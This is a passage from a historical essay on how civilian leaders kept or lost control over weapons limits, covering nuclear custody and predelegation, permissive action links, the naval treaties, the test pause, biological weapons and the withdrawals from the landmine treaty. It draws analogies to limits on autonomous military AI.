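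The German use of gas at Ypres also fits poorly with Legro's argument about military culture. Several German commanders found gas distasteful, but Falkenhayn used it because the army was stuck in the trenches and needed something new. Culture may matter less when a service's preferred way of fighting has already failed.

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for the record on gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. But fear does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945. It also did little to protect London and Berlin from bombing, perhaps because leaders on both sides expected to gain more from bombing than they would lose. A taboo did not stop Churchill from asking for gas, but it may have made officers reluctant to prepare for gas warfare, which then made gas look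 less useful in 1944. In that case, the explanations based on culture and taboo partly overlap.

If Legro is even partly right, the training and plans that a military adopts in peacetime help predict which limits on autonomous weapons will last. An air force that has built its tactics around drones that choose their own targets will have a strong reason to treat the enemy's first ambiguous strike as a violation, while one that sees such drones as a nuisance will more readily call it an accident.

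### What the archives cannot settle

Three weapons and a handful of governments are too few cases to separate these explanations. The cases also influenced one another. Churchill helped decide on both bombing and gas, Germany's submarine campaign made the American one easier to justify, and the memory of gas in 1915 shaped later views of it. All three explanations predict that Britain and Germany would not use gas against each other in the Second World War, so even with a complete archive we could not determine which of them was necessary.

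The papers are misleading in predictable ways. Holtzendorff wrote his memorandum to win an argument, so it shows his case better than his doubts. Officials may also leave the most sensitive conversations unrecorded. Historians have searched for evidence that Roosevelt approved Stark's order in advance, but they still can't say whether he heard of it in those few hours, because the lack of a record doesn't prove that no conversation took place.

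Decisions to keep a limit leave fewer records than decisions to break one. We know why British planners advised against gas in July 1944 because Churchill asked them for a report. On most days of the war nobody asked for such a report, and a leader who never considers using a weapon leaves no record of why. Historians therefore know most about the limits that someone tried to break, which probably makes wartime limits as a whole look weaker than they were.

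The files also cannot show what a different civilian would have done. If Bethmann had resigned in January 1917, the Kaiser might have hesitated, or he might only have appointed a more obedient chancellor six months earlier than he did.

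## Civilian control of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1968

Admiral Stark could start unrestricted submarine warfare in 1941 with a single order because the American navy already had the submarines. After Hiroshima, American civilians tried to make sure that nobody could start atomic warfare in the same way. They relied on orders, on keeping the bombs out of military hands and, from 1962, on locks. Their papers are the fullest record of civilians trying to keep one military decision for themselves, and include two wars in which officers proposed or planned to use nuclear weapons.

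### Truman takes over the decision

Truman did not approve each atomic attack on Japan separately. On 25 July 1945, the army's acting chief of staff ordered the air force to drop its first atomic bomb after about 3 August and additional ones "as soon as made ready" (*Handy to Spaatz*, 1945), so commanders needed no further permission to continue.

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb would be ready after 17 or 18 August. On his memorandum, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb* (1945), Marshall wrote that nobody was to release the bomb "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that the atomic bombing would stop. The July order had let the air force drop atomic bombs when the weather allowed, and Truman had now taken that decision back.

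After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the bombs. One bill would have kept the army in charge of all nuclear programmes. The Arms Control Association says the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it and found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, unintentionally helped them by refusing to give Congress secret information about the bomb. McMahon's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons, meaning physical and legal possession, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, but the Act did not specify who could order their use.

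### The military asks for the bombs

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal went to the White House to ask that the military get back custody of atomic bombs. He argued that divided control would cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before they could trust it. He also argued that the military could store bombs closer to where it would need them, and that its experience would improve later designs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, supported him unanimously, as did the civilian secretaries of the army, navy and air force, so the dispute was not simply between civilians and officers.

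David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that custody was a question of national policy as well as technical skill. In his diary, quoted by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Lilienthal recorded Truman telling the group that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of spending on atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Two days later, Truman refused the request.

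Lilienthal was a party to the dispute, so his diary may favor his own side, but other records also show that Truman distrusted the military with the bomb. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified history written for the Pentagon, quotes Truman as saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop one. His budget director thought that giving atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate" services was a terrible prospect. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman admitted privately that the coming election had influenced him and said he could reconsider afterwards. But in April 1949, after winning the election, he told the commission's advisers that his decision would stand.

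Truman was much less clear about when he would use the bomb. NSC-30, a policy paper of September 1948, instructed the military to plan for atomic war and reserved the decision to the president, without setting any conditions for its use. Officers therefore had to plan around a weapon they might never receive. In 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that preparing for wars both with and without nuclear weapons was very costly. That October, President Dwight Eisenhower allowed the Joint Chiefs to plan on using them whenever this made military sense. He kept the final decision, but Wainstein calls the new policy "in effect a promise" that he would approve their requests.

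### How custody passed to the military

Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the commission could keep the cores while the military stored everything else. In June 1950 the commission gave the military 90 bombs without cores for training. By the end of July, after the Korean War had begun, the air force had 89 sets of non-nuclear parts in Britain. On 6 April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, who acted as the president's personal representative. Eisenhower began sending cores overseas in 1953. Wainstein's figures show how the balance of custody shifted.

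| Year | Weapons held by the civilian commission | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

A summary attached to a White House aide's 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* put the commission's remaining share at less than 10 per cent.

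*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how civilian custody ended through many small decisions, each of which transferred a little more custody to the military. No president ever announced the change. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, speed seemed more important, and Lilienthal's successors fought less hard to keep the weapons. Newer designs also had sealed cores, which made it difficult to store the parts separately, though Wellerstein points out that engineers could have kept the cores removable if civilian custody had still been the priority.

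The commission also had less control over its weapons than the law suggested, even before the numbers changed, because it relied on the armed forces to inspect, maintain and guard many of them. In March 1951 its chairman called the idea of its custody empty for this reason.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

In May 1957 Eisenhower went beyond transferring custody and authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a new order, a policy known as predelegation. He had already approved a narrower version for shooting down aircraft attacking the United States.

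Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, explains that commanders could respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American territory and they couldn't reach the president. They could also respond to a major assault on large American forces abroad, and the text did not clearly require that the enemy had used nuclear weapons first. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe might have been able to start a nuclear war on his own authority. This authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

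A surprise attack could kill the president or cut his communications, and Eisenhower did not want the American response to depend on his survival. He also thought the Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction, and Burr argues that this belief let him tolerate the risks of the instructions. He still tried to reduce those risks. He objected that giving such power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", tightened the wording several times, and limited the readers to six or seven senior officers. A February 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb, 1957), also told commanders to use no more weapons than necessary and to report to the president at once.

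John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, worried that allied governments would find out about the instructions predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons, and would restrict American weapons or even expel American forces. The instructions stayed secret for more than twenty years, and for years the public believed that only the president could start a nuclear war, which was not strictly true. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that the instructions were still in force in the early 1960s.

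In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver describes the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off when they don't. Under what Feaver calls assertive control, civilians keep a tight hold on the weapons. This makes unauthorised use less likely, but the weapons may then go unused after a surprise attack, even if the president would have wanted to retaliate. Delegating control to commanders makes retaliation more certain but raises the risk of unauthorised use. Eisenhower, a retired general who trusted his commanders, was more afraid of being unable to respond than of unauthorised use.

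### Kennedy's locks

By 1961 the United States had placed nuclear weapons all over Western Europe, some on its allies' aircraft and missiles. John F. Kennedy's officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might fire one. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending more until officials had plans to fit them with locks, later known as permissive action links. In June 1962 he ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

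The better type of lock kept a weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without authority during a crisis or battle. They could not guarantee that a weapon would stay unusable if a hostile group captured it. Wiesner expected the programme to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

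Wiesner also answered the objection that hastily installed locks might make the weapons less reliable. He thought the equipment was too simple for that, but agreed that a weapon would not work if the number never arrived. This was a serious worry for an officer at the front, because a Soviet attack might destroy the headquarters that held the number. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' repost of the National Security Archive's notes, reports that a congressional committee had the opposite fear, that front-line commanders would fire without permission "if they were overrun". Officers and politicians therefore had the most reason to disagree about the locks during a Soviet attack.

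The locks did not settle who would decide whether to use the weapons. Any level of command could hold the numbers that opened them, and Wiesner reassured Kennedy that headquarters could always give the numbers to the American officer guarding a weapon, which would restore the previous arrangement. The order also covered only the weapons assigned to NATO. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had studied their feasibility.

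### Korea

The first wartime test of civilian control came in late 1950, when China entered the Korean War and drove back the American-led forces. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) uses American government records and memoirs to reconstruct the discussions about using nuclear weapons. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in Korea, was the most influential officer to call for their use. Kenneth Nichols, the Pentagon's leading nuclear specialist, lobbied each of the Joint Chiefs to use them against Chinese forces. General James Gavin returned from Korea convinced that there were suitable targets for them.

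The Joint Chiefs were unenthusiastic about using atomic bombs in Korea, mostly for practical reasons. They had few bombs and wanted to save them for a war in Europe. They saw few good targets in Korea and feared that if the bomb failed to decide the battle, the Soviet Union would be less afraid of it afterwards. They also cited world opinion and the risk of a wider war. When Truman let slip at a press conference that using the bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Diplomats reported accusations that America was willing to use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

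Vandenberg reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, but Truman refused to use them. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" people in Chinese cities. But he didn't rule out nuclear weapons. The nine bombs he released in April 1951 were for use if the Korean War spread. That month, he dismissed MacArthur for publicly challenging his policy. Although Truman had refused to let a lieutenant-colonel decide when to use nuclear weapons, MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

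Under Eisenhower, civilian leaders were more eager than the officers to use nuclear weapons. In February 1953 Eisenhower suggested that the Kaesong area would be a good target for atomic weapons. In March he agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles complained that the United States was spending vast sums on weapons it couldn't use, much as Royall had in 1948. The Joint Chiefs still doubted the weapons would be useful inside Korea, but thought they would be highly advantageous against targets outside it.

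In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan to attack China, including with atomic weapons, if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions, which would also have broken the limit on gas that Roosevelt announced in 1943. China accepted the terms within weeks and the two sides signed a truce in July, so we can't tell whether Eisenhower would have gone ahead. He was more cautious in 1958. The New York Sun reports that he overruled commanders who were prepared to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait.

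### Vietnam and Fracture Jaw

In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs advised that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese army if China entered the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said he was appalled by how casually they ran such risks. He also said he had privately advised Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, never to use nuclear weapons first, although their public policy still threatened first use.

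The most serious nuclear planning took place in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) traces this planning through documents from Johnson's presidential library. On 31 January, Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House, warned General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of nuclear weapons would arise if the situation at the base became desperate. The next day, Wheeler asked the commanders in the Pacific whether there were suitable targets and if they should make plans.

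Admiral Ulysses Sharp replied that planning was already "well underway" on the Japanese island of Okinawa, under the code name Fracture Jaw. His reply shows that the commanders had begun on their own, although in Tannenwald's earlier account Wheeler asked for the study. Neither Sharp nor William Westmoreland, who commanded in Vietnam, asked to use nuclear weapons immediately. Westmoreland thought he had enough conventional firepower, but he wanted nuclear or chemical weapons to be available if the battle changed dramatically.

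Johnson telephoned Wheeler on 2 February. The next day Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, apologised to the president for having let Ginsburgh raise the subject. Even so, on 7 February Sharp judged the plan detailed enough to carry out, and on 10 February Westmoreland said he would approve his part and send it on. Milonopoulos writes that the planning continued despite an earlier directive from Johnson. But none of the messages he quotes from before 10 February contains a clear order to stop, so the commanders may have misunderstood Johnson rather than disobeyed him.

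Politics in Washington led Johnson to discover how far they had gone. In an interview broadcast on 9 February, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging him for the Democratic presidential nomination, said he knew of demands to use nuclear weapons. An aide remembered Johnson as "extraordinarily upset" when he learned about the planning. Johnson sent word to shut it down, and on 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all work on it and keep its existence secret.

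The officers obeyed quickly once they had a clear order. There were no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam, and moving any there would have required Johnson's approval. His control over the weapons was therefore much stronger than his knowledge of the planning. He also had more than one motive for refusing. He had repeatedly told his staff that he did not want to face this decision, and an opponent was making the rumours public in an election year.

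### Why presidents did not use the bomb

Tannenwald argues that a taboo helped keep nuclear weapons out of these wars. By taboo she means a shared belief that using them is wrong, not just a pattern of non-use. She chose wars in which the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and studied how officials argued about using them. In 1945 officials who doubted the bomb had to make the case against it, but by the 1960s anyone who wanted to use it had to justify even raising the subject.

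The rival explanation is that presidents judged nuclear weapons a poor military choice. It is strongest for 1950, when the stockpile was small and the Joint Chiefs doubted that the targets were suitable. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 weapons and Eisenhower thought some targets suitable, so scarcity no longer explains much. For Vietnam, a 1966 CIA paper and a 1967 study for the Pentagon concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring small military gains and great political damage. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised both Kennedy and Johnson, disagreed about the gains. He thought small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused.

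Fear of escalation also mattered. Officials worried that nuclear attacks on North Vietnam would bring in China, and that the United States might then need more nuclear weapons to win. But the Joint Chiefs, with access to the same intelligence, thought this risk much lower than McNamara did. Tannenwald noticed a similar pattern in Korea, where only officers who wanted to use the bomb found good targets for it. Practical objections may sometimes have been a respectable way to express reluctance, though they may also have caused it.

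The best evidence for a taboo against using nuclear weapons comes from people who disliked it. Eisenhower and Dulles complained about it privately to their own advisers, when they had no public to impress. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, seems to have had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but he expected an uproar at home and abroad. A sceptic could say he was only avoiding ordinary political damage. Tannenwald replies that he would have faced that damage only because so many other people thought nuclear weapons were wrong. The two explanations are compatible in that sense, and Tannenwald doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything.

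Still, the council's approval of the 1953 plan shows that the taboo was not strong enough to stop a government from preparing to break it. Truman and McNamara also described their moral motives largely after the events. Later experiments on public support for nuclear use test more directly how firmly people hold the belief.

If much of the restraint over nuclear weapons came from revulsion at them, a president under pressure to lift a limit on the autonomy of military AI would have far less reason to refuse. Few people regard a drone that chooses its own target with anything like the revulsion Truman felt towards the atomic bomb.

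### Orders, custody and locks in software

A limit on autonomous weapons can easily be written as an order, as in Directive 3000.09. Orders worked well in the nuclear cases when the president knew what was happening, but the Fracture Jaw plan grew for days because Johnson did not know about it. He had to learn of only one secret plan, while a president enforcing a limit on autonomous weapons might have to know the settings on thousands of drones.

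Civilian custody is harder to reproduce for military AI. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold a nuclear core because each core was a scarce object that could be in only one place. Once an army has copied a targeting program onto its drones, it can keep using the copies even if the original is taken back. The closest equivalent to custody is an AI model that runs only on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can cut off access, but the custodian is then a company rather than an elected government.

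Of the nuclear controls, locks have the most direct counterpart in military AI. Engineers could build a drone that enters its autonomous mode only after it receives a secret code, and civilians could decide which headquarters holds the codes. But armies want autonomy most when jamming has cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and the same jamming would block the code. Commanders would therefore ask for the codes before the battle, as Wiesner said headquarters could release the numbers for nuclear weapons. Releasing the codes then would predelegate the decision to use the autonomous mode. A unit that can replace the drone's software to defeat new jamming may also be able to remove the lock.

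A nuclear lock also controls one unmistakable event. A code can confirm that an officer permitted a drone to choose its own targets, but it can't show whether the officer exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". A code would be even less useful for a decision-support system such as Maven, because officials could lock the system but couldn't use a code to make someone check the list of targets it produced.

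## Limits on building and keeping weapons

American presidents tried to control who could use nuclear weapons, but the weapons stayed ready to use. A limit on development goes further, because it can leave a country's forces without the weapon when a war begins. Examples would be a rule against building autonomous weapons or one against training AI models above a certain size.

Governments often decide whether to keep such a limit before any fighting starts, because weapons take time to build. In each of the four cases below, at least one government broke or left a limit while at peace with the rival it feared. Ukraine was the only government to break or leave one during a war with that rival.

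### Japan and the naval treaties

In 1922 five naval powers agreed at Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to the United States. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, thought his country could not afford an arms race with a country that had far more industry.

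Many Japanese officers wanted 70 per cent of America's tonnage. They assumed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack had to be about 1.5 times as large as the defender's. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as large, which was slightly too small. At 60 per cent, it would be 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as large and could expect to win.

A second conference, held in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships.

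| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan got almost exactly the overall share its navy had asked for. The Americans also agreed to finish their last three heavy cruisers late, which would keep Japan above 70 per cent in those ships until 1936. The naval general staff still objected because it wanted 70 per cent in heavy cruisers permanently, and about 78,000 tons of submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

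Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Washington and London. His party had won a clear majority that February. On 1 April his cabinet approved the terms over the objections of Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff. Court officials put off Katō's audience with the emperor until the next day, when it was too late to stop the decision.

Katō's supporters then accused the cabinet of infringing the emperor's "right of supreme command". Under Japan's constitution the emperor commanded the army and navy (Article 11) and decided their size (Article 12). By custom the chiefs of staff advised him on command directly, without going through the cabinet. Hamaguchi's defenders, including the constitutional lawyer Minobe Tatsukichi, replied that the size of the fleet was a matter of budgets and diplomacy, on which the cabinet advised. The constitution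 did not settle the point. The main opposition party took up the navy's charge in parliament because it wanted to bring down the government, even though this meant arguing that elected politicians like its own members had no right to limit the fleet.

Hamaguchi won the argument, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. On 14 November a young nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound the following August. In May 1932 a group of junior naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had led the opposition's attack on the treaty two years earlier. The killers were also angry about rural poverty and corrupt parties, so the treaty alone cannot explain the murder. A naval court sentenced none of them to death, and many people petitioned for leniency. No party leader headed a Japanese government again until after the Second World War.

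In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, pushed out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties. In December 1934 a cabinet led by an admiral gave the two years' notice required to withdraw from the Washington treaty. Japan walked out of another conference in January 1936, and the treaty limits on its navy lapsed at the end of that year. Japan remained bound only by the rule on submarine warfare that became the London Submarine Protocol.

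Civilian leaders wanted this limit and at first had enough control to impose it. They lost that control over the next four years, partly through violence and partly because other civilians had given the navy an argument. Bethmann gave way to his admirals in 1917 and lost his office six months later. Hamaguchi lost his life for standing firm, which probably made his successors less willing to do so.

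Leaving the treaties did not give Japan the fleet it wanted. As Katō Tomosaburō had understood, the limits had held back the United States more than Japan. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could never have matched.

Foreign observers could count ships under construction but could not always measure them. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. The treaties were still in force when the Japanese navy began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, but they did not forbid drawing plans. The navy later built the ship behind screens. It was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons for battleships, and American intelligence underestimated its size for most of the war.

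### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958–61

Designers can't be sure a new kind of nuclear warhead works until they explode one, so a halt to testing limits development. Public pressure for a halt grew after 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout and one of its crew died. The Soviet Union announced a pause in March 1958, just after completing a series of tests. That August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped by early November.

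Eisenhower had reasons to stop nuclear testing besides fallout and world opinion. His science advisers told him that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that a halt after its 1958 tests would preserve the lead. He also hoped that a treaty would get inspectors into the Soviet Union for the first time and lead to wider disarmament.

The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs opposed him, as did Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission until mid-1958. The chiefs wanted tests for lighter missile warheads and for defences against missiles. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. The claim troubled him, because stopping the tests might prevent a less harmful weapon. Opponents of limits on military AI similarly argue that better software will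 spare civilians.

The other dispute was over detection. In August 1958 experts from both sides agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. New American measurements then showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a 1-kiloton one. Nobody had dug a cavity anywhere near the size needed, but critics of a ban used the theory to argue that no inspection would be good enough.

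The pause rested on separate public statements, with no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. He also allowed an exception for experiments to check that a warhead could not explode by accident. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out several dozen of these in 1960 and 1961, and some released nuclear energy equal to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower judged that they were not nuclear tests. That judgment was defensible, but because the experiments were secret, the Soviet Union had no chance to dispute it.

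The chiefs renewed their pressure when Kennedy took office. In the summer of 1961 a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky told him there was no urgent technical need to test, and Kennedy waited. In Moscow the physicist Andrei Sakharov sent Nikita Khrushchev a note advising him not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials, telling him in effect to leave politics to politicians. On 30 August, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, although it had promised two years earlier not to test before the West did. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and more than fifty by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

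On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspection. The Soviet tests continued, and two days later Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground, where they would cause little fallout. He did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. His response was closer to the limited reprisal discussed earlier than to the permanent punishment in the repeated game, and it kept a new agreement possible. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowing underground tests. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty after Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and readiness to resume other tests.

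American civilian leaders kept this limit for almost three years against the advice of their own military chiefs and laboratories, and dropped it only after Khrushchev, who was also a civilian, chose to break it. The Americans detected the Soviet explosions at once but had missed weeks of preparation, and Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had been preparing to test while its diplomats were still negotiating.

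### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, with nearly half a million American troops in Vietnam, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile, and limit its biological research to defense. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The military case for biological weapons was weak. An infected soldier might fight on for days before falling ill, sunlight and wind made the effects hard to predict, and a disease could spread back to the attacker's own troops. Civilian analysts at the Pentagon thought nuclear or conventional weapons could do every mission better. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had asked for the policy review and favoured renouncing the weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep offensive research and some production capacity, mainly as insurance against a Soviet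 programme. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s gave them some support by suggesting that a single aircraft could spread germs over a very large area.

That evidence was also a reason to give up the weapons, because a cheap weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would help poor countries more than the United States, which already had nuclear bombs. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

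Nixon was also criticized for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but he left both out of his announcement and his forces kept using them. He gave up only weapons that his forces were not using. The case shows that a president can overrule the chiefs and adopt a limit in wartime, but it is weak evidence of whether he would have kept the limit if the weapons had seemed likely to win the war.

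Even this order did not reach everyone. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough for thousands of doses, in a laboratory in Washington. The agency's director said he had not known.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also allows work on germs for medicine and defence, and a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make either a vaccine or a weapon.

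The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 the leadership approved a new organisation, later known as Biopreparat, that made weapons under cover of civilian drug research. Prominent biologists had persuaded party leaders that the new science of genetics would produce much better weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

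Civilian control worked in this programme, since the officers and scientists were carrying out their leaders' policy, but the limit still failed. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a fraud. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites. Mutual inspection in the 1970s might have removed that excuse, but Soviet leaders would hardly have agreed to it because they had a forbidden programme to hide.

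### Why Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Its members promise never to use, make or keep such mines "under any circumstances". A 2008 convention does the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Russia and the United States have not joined either convention.

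Lithuania was the first state to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty when it withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *Coalition is shocked by Lithuania's decision to withdraw from the Convention* (ICBL-CMC, 2024) reports that its defence ministry took up the idea after the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that a country preparing its defence should not announce which weapons it will not use, an objection that applies to red lines of any kind (Lex International, *Lithuania’s withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2024). Parliament approved the withdrawal on 18 July 2024 by 103 votes to 1, with three abstentions (Perminas, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*, 2024). Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions (Lieber Institute, *When Security Prevails*), so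 leaving gave it no immediate capability.

The generals in two of the five departing countries had advised their governments to stay in the Ottawa Convention on landmines. Latvia's chief of defence, Leonids Kalnins, said in January 2024 that mines add little to other obstacles, do not stop armoured units, and need people to watch them day and night (The Baltic Times, *Defense minister sees no reason for Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*). He said remotely controlled mines, which the treaty allows, could do the job better. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, accepted this advice. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave (ERR News, *EDF commander*). His staff had found modern weapons that would work at least as well, and Estonia's defence minister named drones as one alternative.

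On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). The same day Estonia's minister, Hanno Pevkur, confirmed that the country's military commander still saw no need for the mines (Estonian Ministry of Defence, *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Pevkur told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025) that the decision was mainly "a deterrence message" and that the region had to act together.

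In Latvia, Sprūds now argued for the exit he had rejected fourteen months earlier. The Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence proposes Latvia's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) refers to a new assessment made with the armed forces. The paper's reasons for leaving are regional solidarity, the Russian threat and the chance to make mines locally, but it does not answer Kalnins's point about the limited value of mines. The full assessment may do so, but governments seldom publish such documents.

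The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee reports in *Utlåtande FsUU 4/2025 rd* (2025) that the armed forces advised against giving up mines when Finland prepared to join the treaty, and that they again found clear military benefits in a review of 2024 and 2025. Finland had about a million mines before it joined, and it spent some €300 million on replacements such as rocket launchers and drones. The committee wanted a cheap weapon that conscripts could use along the 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. It also noted that simple mines keep working when the enemy jams communications, whereas sensor-controlled ones may not.

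Timo Furuholm of the Left Alliance dissented, writing that in the years after the mines had gone, the armed forces had seen no point in bringing them back because other weapons had taken over their role. The foreign ministry had also opposed leaving. Both accounts of the military advice can be true, because officers may regret losing a weapon without thinking it worth reintroducing. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research study published in November 2026, attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to new assessments of Russian tactics in Ukraine, but also to political shifts in Finland and the United States.

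Parliaments agreed by large majorities.

| State | Vote on leaving the landmine treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Overwhelming majority | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 66 to 14, with 2 abstentions | 27 December 2025 |
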